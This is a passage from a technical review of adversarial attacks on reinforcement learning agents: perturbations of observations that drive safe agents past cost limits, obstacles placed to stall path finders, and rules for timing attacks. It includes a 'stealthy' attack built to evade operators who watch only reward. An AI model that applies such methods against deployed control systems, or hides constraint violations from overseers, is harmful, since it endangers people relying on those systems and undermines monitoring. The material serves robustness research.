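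Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the cost limit κ. Every tempting policy must therefore break the limit. An attacked agent still maps true states to actions, so it is also a policy. If the attack raises its reward above that of the best safe policy, its cost must exceed κ.

They also prove that the best safe policy has an expected cost equal to the limit whenever a tempting policy exists, provided that the agent may choose between policies at random at the start of each episode. Suppose the limit is 5, a safe policy has an expected cost of 3, and a tempting policy has an expected cost of 23. An agent that follows the tempting policy in one episode out of ten, and the safe policy in the rest, has an expected cost of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 23 = 5. It stays within the limit and earns more reward than the safe policy alone, so the safe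 policy is not optimal. An optimal agent therefore has no safety margin, and any attack that increases its expected cost breaks the limit.

The experiments used simulated cars, drones and ants in two tasks. The Run task rewards the robot for moving quickly between two boundaries. Each time step adds a cost of 1 if the robot is outside the boundaries and another 1 if it exceeds a speed limit. The Circle task rewards it for following a large circle, but each step outside a strip narrower than the circle adds 1 to the cost. The agents learned with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts the penalty for cost during training, under a cost limit of 5. The table gives averages over five training seeds, with 50 episodes each, for attacks with an L-infinity budget.

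| Task | ε | Cost without attack | Cost under maximum-cost attack | Cost under maximum-reward attack | Reward without attack | Reward under maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 0.16 | 184.04 | 184.08 | 561 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 0.00 | 79.00 | 78.82 | 346 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 1.30 | 65.56 | 120.68 | 703 | 714 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 1.32 | 38.56 | 89.23 | 447 | 296 |
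| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 4.55 | 24.14 | 20.01 | 707 | 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 4.47 | 67.43 | 80.59 | 187 | 232 |

Both attacks raised the cost far above the limit in every task. Random noise of the same maximum size raised it to between 2 and 30. The cost under noise was fairly close to the cost under the weaker attack in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, but not in the other tasks. On Car-Run, a cost of 184 in 200 steps means that the car broke at least one rule in 92 or more of those steps. Its reward also rose by 11 per cent, which suggests that it was speeding.

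The maximum-reward attack raised the average reward in four tasks, so an operator monitoring only task performance would see nothing wrong in them. Liu and colleagues call such an attack stealthy. But in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle it lowered the reward, by 83 per cent in Drone-Circle. The argument about tempting policies can't explain the violations in these two tasks, because it applies only when the attack raises reward. The drone may simply have lost control. Most of the trained agents were also well within the cost limit before the attack, unlike the optimal policy in the proof.

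The maximum-reward attack caused a higher cost than the maximum-cost attack in four tasks, although the difference on Car-Run was negligible. This is odd because no attack could raise cost more than the maximum-cost attack if both critics were exact and the attacker could plan over the whole episode. In practice, the attacker maximises one step at a time and relies on learned critics. Liu and colleagues suggest that the better attack depends on which critic is more accurate. A well-trained safe agent seldom incurs any cost, so its cost critic may have few useful examples to learn from, whereas its reward critic gets information at nearly every step.

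Following Q_r downwards instead, as an ordinary critic attack does, reduced the reward by 65 on Car-Run and by 180 on Ant-Run, but the average cost stayed below 1.2 in all four tasks that Liu and colleagues tested this way. A slower robot is less likely to break a speed limit. An attacker who wants to cause violations therefore can't assume that lowering the value will cause them.

On Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack also caused violations in agents trained with three safe-learning algorithms other than PPO-Lagrangian, raising their average cost from below 0.5 to between 23 and 168.

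Liu and colleagues also keep Q at the true state because a false observation may describe a state that never occurred in training, where the critic's estimate could be badly wrong. Holding the state input at s₀ makes the optimisation more stable, although the critic still has to estimate values for unfamiliar actions. The attacker takes up to 200 gradient steps per observation, and the search usually converges within 10 milliseconds. The update printed in the paper subtracts the gradient, which would lower Q instead of raising it, so the sign is worth checking in any implementation.

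### Training agents on the attack

Researchers have also used critic attacks to train agents, with conflicting results. Pattanaik and colleagues took trained DDPG agents for Hopper and Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, and continued their training under the gradient attack, with budgets of 0.03 and 0.05. The retrained agents then earned more reward across a range of changes to the robots' physical parameters than ordinary agents with the same total amount of training. The comparison covered only physical changes, and the paper does not report how much the attack itself lowered the DDPG agents' returns.

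Zhang and colleagues found that training an agent under the critic attack often lowered its returns under false observations. A Hopper agent attacked at every training step earned 973 without an attack and 62 under attack, compared with 3,302 and 2,504 for the ordinary agent. An agent attacked at half of its training steps earned 1,789 under attack, still less than the ordinary agent.

Liu and colleagues had more success with safety costs. They increased the perturbation budget gradually during training so that a strong attacker would not stop the agent from exploring early on. Agents trained under the maximum-cost attack kept their average cost between 0 and 3 under the same attack at test time, but lost between 10 and 56 per cent of their unattacked reward. The gradual increase may have helped, but the goal was also easier in one respect, because an agent can often avoid safety costs by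 moving more cautiously, while an agent judged on reward has to keep performing the task.

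## Blocking a path-finding agent where its value rises fastest

An attacker who can add obstacles to the map can disrupt a path-finding agent without falsifying its readings. *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2018) uses a trained agent's value function to decide where to put an obstacle. The agents learned with A3C to cross a square grid from a start cell to a goal, past randomly scattered obstacles. An agent senses only whether there is an obstacle at its position, which directions are open and whether it has reached the goal, so there is no image of the map that an attacker could corrupt with invisible pixel noise.

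The attacker instead adds a "baffle", a short wall in plain view. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the baffle leaves a way round. An agent using Q-learning, an older method that keeps its Q values in a table, found the way round, but the A3C agents often got stuck or wandered for a long time.

### From a value map to a set of baffles

Chen and colleagues first collected baffles that had worked and noticed that they all lay on one strip of the map. They then plotted the critic's value for each position and found that the strip followed the direction in which the value rose fastest. They named it the gradient band. Their algorithm constructs the band, and the baffles across it, for any map on which the attacker can read the trained agent's values:

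1. Compute V(x, y) for every position and replace it with V_max − V(x, y), where V_max is the largest value on the map. The original value is highest near the goal, so this turns the climb towards the goal into a descent.
2. Follow the gradient downhill from the start and record each point along the way. Stop when a step lowers the value by less than a set threshold.
3. Fit a polynomial y = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖxᵏ to these points by least squares.
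4. Measure the distance from the curve to the edges of the map's own obstacles, and find the nearest edge on each side. Shift one copy of the curve to pass through each of these two points. The two copies bound the gradient band. If there are obstacles on only one side, use a corner of the map to set the other bound.
5. Take each row and each column of the grid in turn, and build a baffle along the part of it that lies inside the band.

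Suppose the fitted curve is y = x, and the nearest obstacles put the bounds at y = x + 3 and y = x − 2. The baffle in column x = 8 then runs from y = 6 to y = 11, and the one in row y = 8 runs from x = 5 to x = 10. An N × N map gives up to 2(N − 1) baffles, which is 38 for a 20 × 20 map and 198 for a 100 × 100 map. The attacker tries each baffle separately, so each altered map contains only one.

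The fitted curve only roughly approximates the steepest route. A polynomial has one y for each x, so it can't represent a route that doubles back. The algorithm also chooses separate step sizes for x and y, which can turn the descent away from the true gradient.

The algorithm uses the direction of the gradient but not its size, so it lays baffles along the whole length of the band, even where the value hardly rises.

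### Results on 10,000 maps

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 random maps in each of ten sizes. They took an agent trained on the original map and ran it on each altered version. An attack succeeded if the agent missed the goal or took longer than a time threshold. They combined the two conditions in a score,

F = ω₁ · max(0, T − τ) + ω₂ · D,

where T is the time taken, τ the threshold and D the straight-line distance from the agent's final position to the goal. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ add up to 1, with the larger weight on distance. Any score above zero counts as a success.

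The table gives the average success rate for each map size. The last column shows how many of the successful baffles stopped working after the researchers retrained the agent on one of the others.

| Map size | Baffles that succeeded | Successful baffles that failed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 94.44% | 98.64% |
| 20 × 20 | 96.59% | 97.22% |
| 30 × 30 | 94.83% | 96.36% |
| 40 × 40 | 95.15% | 95.67% |
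| 50 × 50 | 94.90% | 95.70% |
| 60 × 60 | 93.22% | 94.55% |
| 70 × 70 | 93.48% | 93.02% |
| 80 × 80 | 92.77% | 94.17% |
| 90 × 90 | 92.70% | 94.05% |
| 100 × 100 | 91.91% | 93.89% |

The paper also lists 16 individual attacks, four on each of four maps. In 12 of them the agent never reached the goal, and in three it arrived after 85, 94 and 109 seconds. In the last it arrived after 8 seconds, so that attack failed. The three late arrivals took more than ten times as long as the 8-second run, far longer than a short detour should take.

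The scores of the late arrivals imply a threshold of 30 seconds and weights of 0.25 for time and 0.75 for distance. F is a poor measure of severity. On one map, an agent that stopped about four cells from the goal scored 8.18, while an agent that reached the goal after 85 seconds scored 13.75. Chen and colleagues regard missing the goal as the worse outcome, so the first agent should have scored higher. This flaw doesn't affect the success rates, which depend only on whether F is above zero.

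Other features of the experiment could inflate the rates. A baffle that happened to block the only route would count as a successful attack, and the paper describes no check that each altered map still has an open route. It also doesn't report how often the agents failed on the original maps. The threshold is in seconds, not steps, so the results depend on the computer's speed. The paper doesn't say whether the threshold rises with map size. If it stayed at 30 seconds, an agent would have far less time to spare on a 100 × 100 map than on a 10 × 10 map.

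### How a baffle with a way round can stop an agent

Suppose the goal lies to the right and a vertical baffle blocks the way. The agent keeps the action probabilities it learned without the baffle: 0.9 for right and 0.05 each for up and down. A blocked move leaves the agent where it is.

If the baffle is one cell long, the agent needs 10 steps on average to get clear of it, because it moves sideways in only one step out of ten. If the baffle is three cells long and the agent starts at its middle, it must move two cells to one side and often turns back on the way, so it needs 40 steps on average. A baffle of five cells takes 90. A policy that moves right with probability 0.99 takes ten times as long in each case, and one that always picks its most probable action never gets past the baffle.

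Real agents may do better than this because they can sense that a direction is blocked. But an agent trained on only one map may never have encountered a wall at that spot, so it would have had little reason to learn a detour there.

In this model, the delay depends on the length of the baffle and the action probabilities, not on the slope of the value function. Any baffle of the same length across the agent's route would therefore cause the same delay.

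### Whether the gradient adds anything

The gradient band may be little more than the agent's usual route. A well-trained policy moves towards higher values, so a line that climbs the value function from the agent's starting point should stay close to the path the agent takes. If so, an attacker without access to the critic could find nearly the same band by watching the agent cross the map once.

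Chen and colleagues use other defences as baselines and report no comparison with other ways of placing obstacles, such as laying baffles across the observed route or at random. Their results therefore show that baffles in the gradient band do harm, but not that they do more harm than baffles placed without using the gradient.

The pattern that led them to the algorithm doesn't settle this either. A baffle far from the agent's route would rarely affect the agent, so the successful baffles would lie along the route whether or not the slope mattered.

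Randomly placed baffles would serve as a baseline, as random noise does in tests of attacks on observations. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows why this baseline matters. In the Atari game Amidar, a small, plausible change to the true state of the game, made without any adversarial search, cut a trained DQN agent's reward by an order of magnitude. If A3C path finders are that brittle, baffles in many other places might stop them too.

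A fair test would compare baffles of equal length placed at random, in the gradient band, and across the agent's observed route, and would confirm that every altered map still has a route. If random baffles stopped the agent 30 per cent of the time and the other two kinds both stopped it 94 per cent of the time, using the critic would have given the attacker no advantage over observing the route. The most informative maps would be those on which the line of steepest value increase differs from the agent's route.

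Some evidence also suggests that steepness alone does not predict damage. In the failed attacks that Chen and colleagues examined, the baffles were close to the start or to the goal. Suppose that V is 0.9^d at d steps from the goal. The value then rises by 0.0135 in a step taken 20 steps away and by 0.1 in the last step to the goal. The failures near the start are what steepness would predict, since the slope is gentle there, but baffles near the goal should have worked best because the slope is steepest there.

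The prediction was doubtful from the outset because of discounting. Blocking the agent for one time step lowers its value by 0.09 if it is one step from the goal and by 0.012 if it is 20 steps away. On a 20-step route, however, the loss beside the goal comes 19 steps later, so it is also 0.012 when discounted back to the start. Similarly, a detour that adds four steps lowers the return at the start from 0.9²⁰ (0.122) to 0.9²⁴ (0.080), wherever on the route it occurs. So under this value function, a baffle is worse for the agent in one place than another only if it takes longer to get round there.

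That would make all places equal for a fixed delay, but it doesn't explain why baffles at the two ends failed. Perhaps the agents had visited the cells around the start and the goal so often in training that they had learned several ways through them. Chen and colleagues don't test this. The scoring rule doesn't explain the failures either, because an agent that stops one cell short of the goal still counts as a success for the attacker.

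The pattern is also based on few cases. The paper examines two failed baffles on a 20 × 20 map and four on maps of each of three larger sizes, and it does not report how many baffles near the start or the goal succeeded.

Another path-finding attack offers some support for the pattern near the goal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, describe work from 2017 by a different Liu and colleagues, who attacked value iteration networks. These networks contain a built-in planning module that imitates the repeated calculation of values. The attack scores each possible obstacle by three rules:

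- An obstacle far from the planned path disturbs it less.
- An obstacle near a turning point is the most likely to succeed.
- An obstacle close to the goal is less likely to change the path.

These rules use only the planned path and the map layout, so an attacker can apply them without a gradient. But they concern changes to the path, and a changed path is not always a failure. *A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples* (2018) addresses this by classifying the results of such attacks automatically instead of by eye. According to the 2019 survey, its four classes are paths that never reach the goal, forked paths, detours and unchanged paths. A similar classification would have made the A3C results easier to interpret, because some detours are the correct response to a new wall.

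### Retraining on a single baffle

Chen and colleagues also used the baffles for defence. For each map, they retrained the agent on a version containing one randomly chosen successful baffle, then tested it against all the other successful baffles. Between 93 and 99 per cent of these no longer worked.

The paper's text gives 93.89 per cent as the lowest protection rate, but its table has 93.02 per cent for 70 × 70 maps. The table may contain a misprint. Elsewhere the paper gives 95.50 per cent for the method as a whole, while the table's ten entries average 95.33. If the 95.50 is an average over the ten sizes, the entry for 70 × 70 should be about 94.75, which would make 93.89 the lowest rate and the text correct.

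Conventional adversarial training, which uses many altered maps, gave slightly better protection (96.54 per cent) than training with a single baffle. Gradient regularisation, which penalises a network for responding strongly to small changes in its input, reached 83.67 per cent. The main advantage of training with a single baffle was speed. It took 256 seconds on 10 × 10 maps, compared with 984 for conventional adversarial training, and 1,456 seconds on 100 × 100 maps, compared with 32,259.

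Practice on one baffle helped the agent against dozens of others, which suggests that the attack exploits a general weakness in the agent rather than a different flaw for each baffle. The agent may, for example, never have had to go around an unexpected wall. The baffles that still worked after retraining mostly stood where the band was already crowded with obstacles, which may make the way around harder to find.

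The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it has no control for the extra training. Chen and colleagues would have needed a second group of agents that trained for the same additional time on the original map, and a third that practised with a wall somewhere else. If those agents resisted the baffles equally well, the gradient band would not explain the protection.

The researchers also tested the defence only against baffles generated from the agent's values before retraining. Retraining changes those values, so an attacker who could read the new critic could trace a new band and lay new baffles across it. The paper's claim that training on one example makes an agent immune to many others therefore covers only baffles from one map, computed for an earlier version of the agent.

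### Attacks on DQN and on the time spent retraining

Members of the same group had already attacked DQN path finding in *Adversarial Examples Construction Towards White-Box Q Table Variation in DQN Pathfinding Training* (Bai, Niu and colleagues, 2018). They used the agent's Q values to find points on the map where an obstacle would interfere with its training. In their 2019 survey, Chen and colleagues explain the two kinds of vulnerable point that Bai, Niu and colleagues looked for.

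One kind of point lies on a boundary between regions where the agent prefers different actions, meaning that its best action differs from that of at least one neighbour. The attacker keeps only the boundary points where the difference between the Q values for moving down and moving right is among the lowest 3 per cent on the map. Comparing only these two actions suits a map whose goal lies below and to the right of the start.

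The other kind lies on the path, where the largest Q value changes sharply from one point to the next. The attacker plots these values along the path, measures the angle between successive line segments and keeps the largest 1 per cent. This is closer to the idea behind the gradient band, although here the attacker looks for sudden changes in slope as well as steepness.

A near-tie between actions is a different kind of weakness from a steep slope in the value function, because switching once between nearly equal actions barely reduces the agent's expected return. An obstacle placed at a near-tie must therefore harm the agent in another way, such as by closing one of the routes or disrupting what the agent learns next.

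The survey lists seven candidate points on one map. Six of them interfered with the agent, including one that was not on its path. The seventh, which did not interfere, had the largest difference between the two Q values, 0.70, which fits the first criterion. It also had the second-largest listed angle, 77 degrees, but a point with an angle of 69 degrees did interfere. Seven points are too few to show that either criterion works, and the maps in these experiments were only 16 × 16 and 17 × 17.

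The attack also became less accurate as training went on. With enough training, the agent settled on a path despite the obstacle, so the attack mostly slowed its learning. The A3C attack in the 2018 paper, by contrast, targets a trained agent that can't learn any further.

In *Adversarial retraining attack of asynchronous advantage actor‐critic based pathfinding*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) aim to make the agent lose time. In their setting, a baffle triggers a long period of retraining, which continues until the A3C agent finds its way again. In a warehouse, one of the applications they mention, a robot is out of use while it retrains, even if it eventually recovers. They again use the gradient band to position the baffle, and report a 95 per cent success rate with a single baffle averaging 2.95 cells in length.

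A successful attack with short baffles can't depend on sealing off the goal, because retraining ends when the agent finds a path. This removes one doubt about the earlier results. In the model above, a three-cell baffle could also delay an agent for 40 steps, or for 400 if it moved right with probability 0.99. But the 95 per cent figure is not a replication of the 2018 figures, because the attack has a different aim and comes from several of the same researchers.

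No independent group appears to have replicated the gradient-band results. Other work on harmful obstacles has mostly measured or optimised their effect more directly. In a maze experiment, *Learning to Design Games* (2017) arranges the walls to maximise the number of steps an agent needs to cross. Because adding a solid wall changes the maze abruptly, the experiment also includes "soft" walls, which block a move with some probability. That probability can change gradually, so a designer can calculate how changing the wall itself affects the agent's performance.

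*Adversarial Obstacle Placement with Spatial Point Processes for Optimal Path Disruption* (2025) studies how the geometric pattern of obstacles affects the cost of travelling through them. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026), which attacks robots that move objects, scores the space between start and goal with a heatmap and places a limited number of obstacles to cover as much of the total score as possible. It excludes positions too close to the start or the goal, where an obstacle could make the task impossible for any planner.

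## Choosing when, where and how strongly to perturb

Most of the observation attacks described so far can change every input at every time step. This makes them easier to detect, and much of the effort is wasted because many time steps and inputs barely affect the return. A more selective attacker has to decide when to act, which inputs to change and by how much. A critic can help with all three decisions, but the useful information isn't always in its gradient.

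### Slope, level and gap

Suppose a car can steer left or right. In one state, it is sliding on ice near the edge of a road, where steering has almost no effect but every centimetre from the edge matters. In another, it is at a junction on a dry road, where one turn leads to its destination and the other leads into a river.

| | Sliding on ice | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the policy | 5 | 5 |
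| Change in value per metre | 20 | 0 |
| Q of the better action | 5 | 5 |
| Q of the worse action | 4.9 | −5 |
| Loss from a physical push of 0.1 metres | 2 | 0 |
| Largest loss from one false observation | 0.1 | 10 |

An attacker who can push the car should do so on the ice, where the gradient of V is large, but one who can falsify a single observation should wait for the junction, even though the gradient is zero there. The value itself doesn't help the attacker choose between these two states because it is 5 in both.

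The gap between the Q values limits how much expected return the agent can lose from one false observation. The attacker causes that loss only if a perturbation within the budget makes the policy switch actions, and whether one does depends on the policy, not on the gap.

### Waiting for a high value

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used the critic's value estimate only to time their attack. They trained an A3C agent to play Pong and computed perturbations by applying the fast gradient sign method to the policy. They perturbed a frame if the critic's estimate for the original frame was above 1.4, because they reasoned that the agent was then close to scoring.

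This rule altered about 120 frames per episode. Kos and Song compared it with perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode, and found the value-based attack much more effective. They reported the scores only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The budget is also unclear, since ε is 0.001 in the text and 0.005 in the plot titles.

The two attacks also differed in how they spread perturbations over time. A high value usually lasts for several frames, so the threshold rule tends to produce runs of consecutive perturbed observations. Perturbing every tenth frame gives the agent nine unperturbed frames in which to move the paddle back. A fairer baseline would have used runs of the same length at random times.

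In another of their experiments, the attacker computed a new perturbation only at every tenth frame but kept applying it to the nine frames in between. This attack was as effective as one that computed a new perturbation for every frame, which suggests that an old perturbation still works on the next few frames and that continuous interference does far more damage than isolated interference. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the link between time steps by training a model to generate perturbations correlated with earlier ones.

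A high value is also an imperfect sign that the next action matters. If the agent has just hit a shot that its opponent can't reach, the value is high, but the agent will win the point whatever it does next. A value threshold also depends on how the rewards are defined. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ) but doesn't change the value function's gradients or the gaps between action values. With γ = 0.99, an extra reward of 0.1 per step would raise every value by 10, so a threshold of 1.4 would select a different set of states.

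### Waiting for a decisive action

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the gap between actions instead. For an A3C agent, they measured

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s),

the difference between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions. For DQN, they first turned the Q values into probabilities with the softmax function. The attacker acts only if c(s) reaches a threshold, and then looks for a perturbation that makes the agent choose its least preferred action.

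In the Pong example, a perturbation at frame 84, when the ball is close to the paddle, makes the agent move down instead of up and miss. At frame 25, the ball is far away, c is below the threshold, and a perturbation does not affect the score.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on five Atari games. On average, attacking about 25 per cent of the time steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. This shows that an attacker can skip most steps, but it doesn't show that the rule chooses steps well, because they report no attack on a random quarter of the steps for comparison.

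The softmax version of c depends on the scale of the rewards. With two actions and a Q gap of g, it equals tanh(g/2), which is appropriately low for the car on ice (0.05) and high at the junction (0.9999). But if the designer multiplied all rewards by 100, the gap on the ice would grow from 0.1 to 10 and c would be 0.9999 there too. For A3C, the probabilities measure how firmly the agent prefers an action rather than how much it would lose by taking another. Training can make an agent almost certain to choose an action that is only slightly better.

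Such measures can be checked against what Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, call the true criticality of a moment. This is the expected loss of discounted reward if the agent takes n random actions before returning to its policy. For n = 1, it equals V(s) minus the average Q value over all actions, which gives 0.05 on the ice and 5 at the junction. Estimating true criticality requires simulating many continuations from the same moment, which is usually too slow to do in real time. Grushin and colleagues therefore treat the gap used by Lin and colleagues as a substitute that is faster to compute but may be low at critical moments or high at harmless ones.

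They then used simulations to convert the gap into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take with high confidence that it will not lose more than a set amount. For an A3C agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the lowest 5 per cent of safety margins contained 47 per cent of the agent's losses. If the margins carried no information, that share would have been about 5 per cent. The gap is therefore a useful guide to how much the agent stands to lose, at least in this game. However, the losses came from the agent's own play rather than an attack, and random actions usually do less harm than the worst ones.

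Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a rule based on the gap also looks only one step ahead and needs a finite list of actions. Their attack predicts the results of several steps, and in Pong it needed to perturb only two steps. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes a timed attack for continuous actions and criticises earlier rules for lacking a theoretical basis.

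Continuous actions are not a serious obstacle if the attacker has a critic for Q(s,a). The attacker can first compute a false observation s′ and then use it only if V(s₀) − Q(s₀, π(s′)) is large enough. This test measures the expected loss from the action the perturbation would cause, rather than from the worst possible action.

### Changing only some of the inputs

An attacker can also limit the number of inputs that change. When each input has its own limit κᵢ, as in the attack on drones, changing it by that limit has a predicted effect of κᵢ|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is its gradient entry. An attacker who may change k inputs should therefore pick those with the k largest products, which aren't always those with the largest gradients. For example, an input with a gradient of 2 and a limit of 0.1 has a predicted effect of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for an input with a gradient of 0.5 and a limit of 1.

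This works for small changes, but an attack on only a few pixels often has to change them a great deal to affect an agent, and the linear estimate may then be badly wrong. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, avoided gradients. Their attacker sees only the policy's inputs and output probabilities, and uses a genetic algorithm to search for the positions and brightness values of one to ten pixels. The algorithm keeps the best candidates, recombines and mutates them, and stops as soon as the agent's preferred action changes.

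Qu and colleagues chose the frames using the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. Low entropy means that the agent strongly prefers some actions, so the rule resembles the one based on the gap. It also has a similar problem of scale. The same entropy threshold led to far fewer attacks on DQN agents than on the others, probably because DQN's Q values can be close together, which makes the action probabilities nearly equal.

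They tested agents trained with DQN, PPO and two other algorithms on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing one pixel of the 84 × 84 screen in the selected frames cut the reward of all four agents by more than half. The DQN agent's reward fell from 224 to 13.7 when the attacker changed one pixel in an average of six frames per episode, or about one for each of the player's five lives. Episodes averaged 535 frames. The pixel could take any brightness, however, so these perturbations would break the L-infinity budgets used in most other attacks, which limit how much any pixel can change.

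In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to mark each input as critical or redundant, with the aim of reducing the victim's return over whole episodes. The attacker then computes a fast-gradient-sign perturbation and multiplies it by β for critical inputs and by 1 − β for redundant ones. The gradient comes from a loss that measures how far the perturbation moves the policy's action, not from a critic.

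The value of β depends on how much larger the average gradient is for the critical inputs:

β = σ( g_critical / (g_critical + g_redundant) ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The paper states that β approaches 1 when the critical inputs dominate. But the fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula as printed can only give values between 0.5 and 0.73. Redundant inputs therefore always receive at least 27 per cent of the budget ε, and critical ones never receive more than 73 per cent.

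The victim was a PPO agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot with 34 state inputs. The table gives the mean reward over ten episodes with ε = 0.125, followed by the standard deviation.

| Terrain | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Strongest other attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.975 ± 0.001 | 0.932 ± 0.008 | 0.777 ± 0.197 | 0.623 ± 0.328 |
| Hills | 0.920 ± 0.003 | 0.811 ± 0.184 | 0.769 ± 0.207 | 0.698 ± 0.181 |
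| Obstacles | 0.881 ± 0.011 | 0.820 ± 0.021 | 0.588 ± 0.458 | 0.486 ± 0.572 |

The masked attack had the lowest mean on every terrain, but its lead over the strongest alternative was at most about 1.3 standard errors, so ten episodes are too few to establish that lead. On flat ground, the robot fell in four of ten episodes under the masked attack, as often as under two of the other attacks.

The ordinary gradient points towards a different action, whether or not that action is worse. The mask may do more damage with smaller changes because it reduces those that push the action in a harmless direction. Using the full ε for every input would be best if the gradient pointed towards lower return and the return were linear. A critic's gradient through the policy addresses the problem more directly, but the experiment didn't include a critic attack, so it can't show which method is better.

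### Setting the strength so that the agent can still learn

An attacker who wants to do damage should perturb the agent most strongly when it has the most reward to lose, but a researcher who uses attacks to train a more robust agent may need to perturb it most weakly then. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from strong perturbations in open country, but the same perturbations make it fall every time it crosses the bridge. If there is no other route, it never learns to reach the goal.

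Their solution is to preserve a chosen share α of the reward. Let Q_nominal be the best attainable return without an attack, and Q_worst the best attainable return under the most damaging attack allowed. An attack preserves the share α if some policy adapted to it can still earn at least

Q_worst + α (Q_nominal − Q_worst)

from every state and action. If the two returns are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to earn 68.

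In the experiments, the attacker gets the perturbation's direction from a single step of the corrected critic attack, which passes the critic's gradient back through the actor. The attacker then scales this gradient to a Euclidean length of η, so even a tiny, unreliable gradient produces a full-strength step, as it would with the sign function.

A separate network chooses the strength. It estimates the return that would follow if the attacker used strength η now and reward-preserving attacks afterwards. At each time step, the attacker does the following:

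1. Estimate the return with no attack and with constant attacks at the maximum strength, and use them to calculate the return to preserve.
2. Try 40 candidate strengths and find the largest one, η*, whose estimated return is still high enough.
3. Draw the actual strength from an exponential distribution that puts 99 per cent of its probability below η*.

If the target return is 68, the attacker may use a strength of 0.2 in open country, where it leaves an estimated return of 75, but must use less than 0.05 on the bridge, where that strength already reduces the estimate to 60. The random draw makes most attacks much weaker than the limit, with an average strength of about 0.22η*, but occasional stronger attacks give the network examples to learn from.

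The guarantee holds only approximately in practice. Nobody knows the best policy under attack while the agent is still learning, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. The estimates also come from networks that must adapt as the agent changes.

The agent learns to avoid danger when α is low, but mostly learns to recover when α is high. When returns lie at the preserved minimum, the agent prefers a safer route only if the route's worst-case advantage exceeds α/(1 − α) times the return the agent gives up by taking it when there is no attack. Suppose the bridge route earns 10 without an attack and a detour earns 8. The detour's worst-case return must then exceed the bridge's by more than 3 if α is 0.6, but only by about 0.86 if α is 0.3.

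Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, using an agent trained with soft actor-critic, which learns Q critics and a policy that chooses actions partly at random. They then trained the agent under attack for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at a constant attack strength did well mainly at that strength. Training with uniformly random strengths worked over a wider range, and reward-preserving training with α at 0.6 gave still higher returns, both with and without attacks. In the appendix, however, some agents trained for a particular strength did slightly better at that strength than those given reward-preserving training.

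These results come from three training runs per setting on one task, and they cover only attacks that falsify observations. HalfCheetah is also a weak test of the argument about the bridge, because its episodes don't end when the robot falls over. The paper reports similar results with a random direction in place of the critic's gradient, which suggests that much of the benefit came from adjusting the strength of the perturbation.

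## When the critic's gradient is a poor guide

Schott and colleagues got similar training results when they replaced the critic's gradient with a random direction. This may be because a learned critic's gradient sometimes gives an attacker very little information, even when the critic is good enough to train the agent.

An attacker who falsifies an observation wants the gradient Jᵀ∇ₐQ(s₀, a), where J is the policy's Jacobian, but can only compute Jᵀ∇ₐQ̂(s₀, a), where Q̂ is the critic's estimate of Q. The computed gradient is therefore wrong by

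Jᵀ∇ₐ(Q̂ − Q).

The accuracy of the critic's gradient depends on the slope of the critic's error, not its size. A critic that overestimates every return by 1,000 still has the right gradient, but the ripple in the earlier example can reverse the gradient even though it is never larger than 0.01.

### Training fits values, not slopes

Most critics learn by temporal differences. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, and then takes action a′ in the next state s′. Training adjusts the critic to shrink the gap

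δ = r + γQ̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a).

If Q̂ is exact, the Bellman equation makes this gap zero on average. The slope of Q̂ does not appear in it.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, showed how this affects algorithms such as DDPG, whose actor learns by following ∇ₐQ̂. They proved that the error in the actor's update is at most L/(1 − γ) times the average length of ∇ₐ(Q − Q̂) over the states the agent visits, where L limits how strongly the action responds to the policy's weights. The bound, like the attack, depends on the slope of the critic's error.

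They then measured that slope on Pendulum, a small task in which one motor swings a pole upright. They fixed a randomly initialised policy and trained only its critic, with four runs in total. Their simulator was differentiable, so they could compute the true action-gradient from the rewards along each trajectory. A critic trained by temporal differences failed completely to predict the gradient, while one also trained to match slopes became steadily more accurate.

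This is good evidence that fitting values does not automatically fit slopes, but how much the slope errors would hurt an attack is less clear. An action in Pendulum is a single number, so an attacker taking sign steps needs only the sign of the slope, but the experiment reports the size of the error. The experiment also used a random policy, whereas an attacker's victim has finished training.

D'Oro and Jaśkowski were surprised that agents learn reasonably good policies from such poor gradients. Perhaps the errors partly cancel, since each update to the actor averages over many states. An attacker can't rely on such cancellation, because each false observation depends on the gradient at one state.

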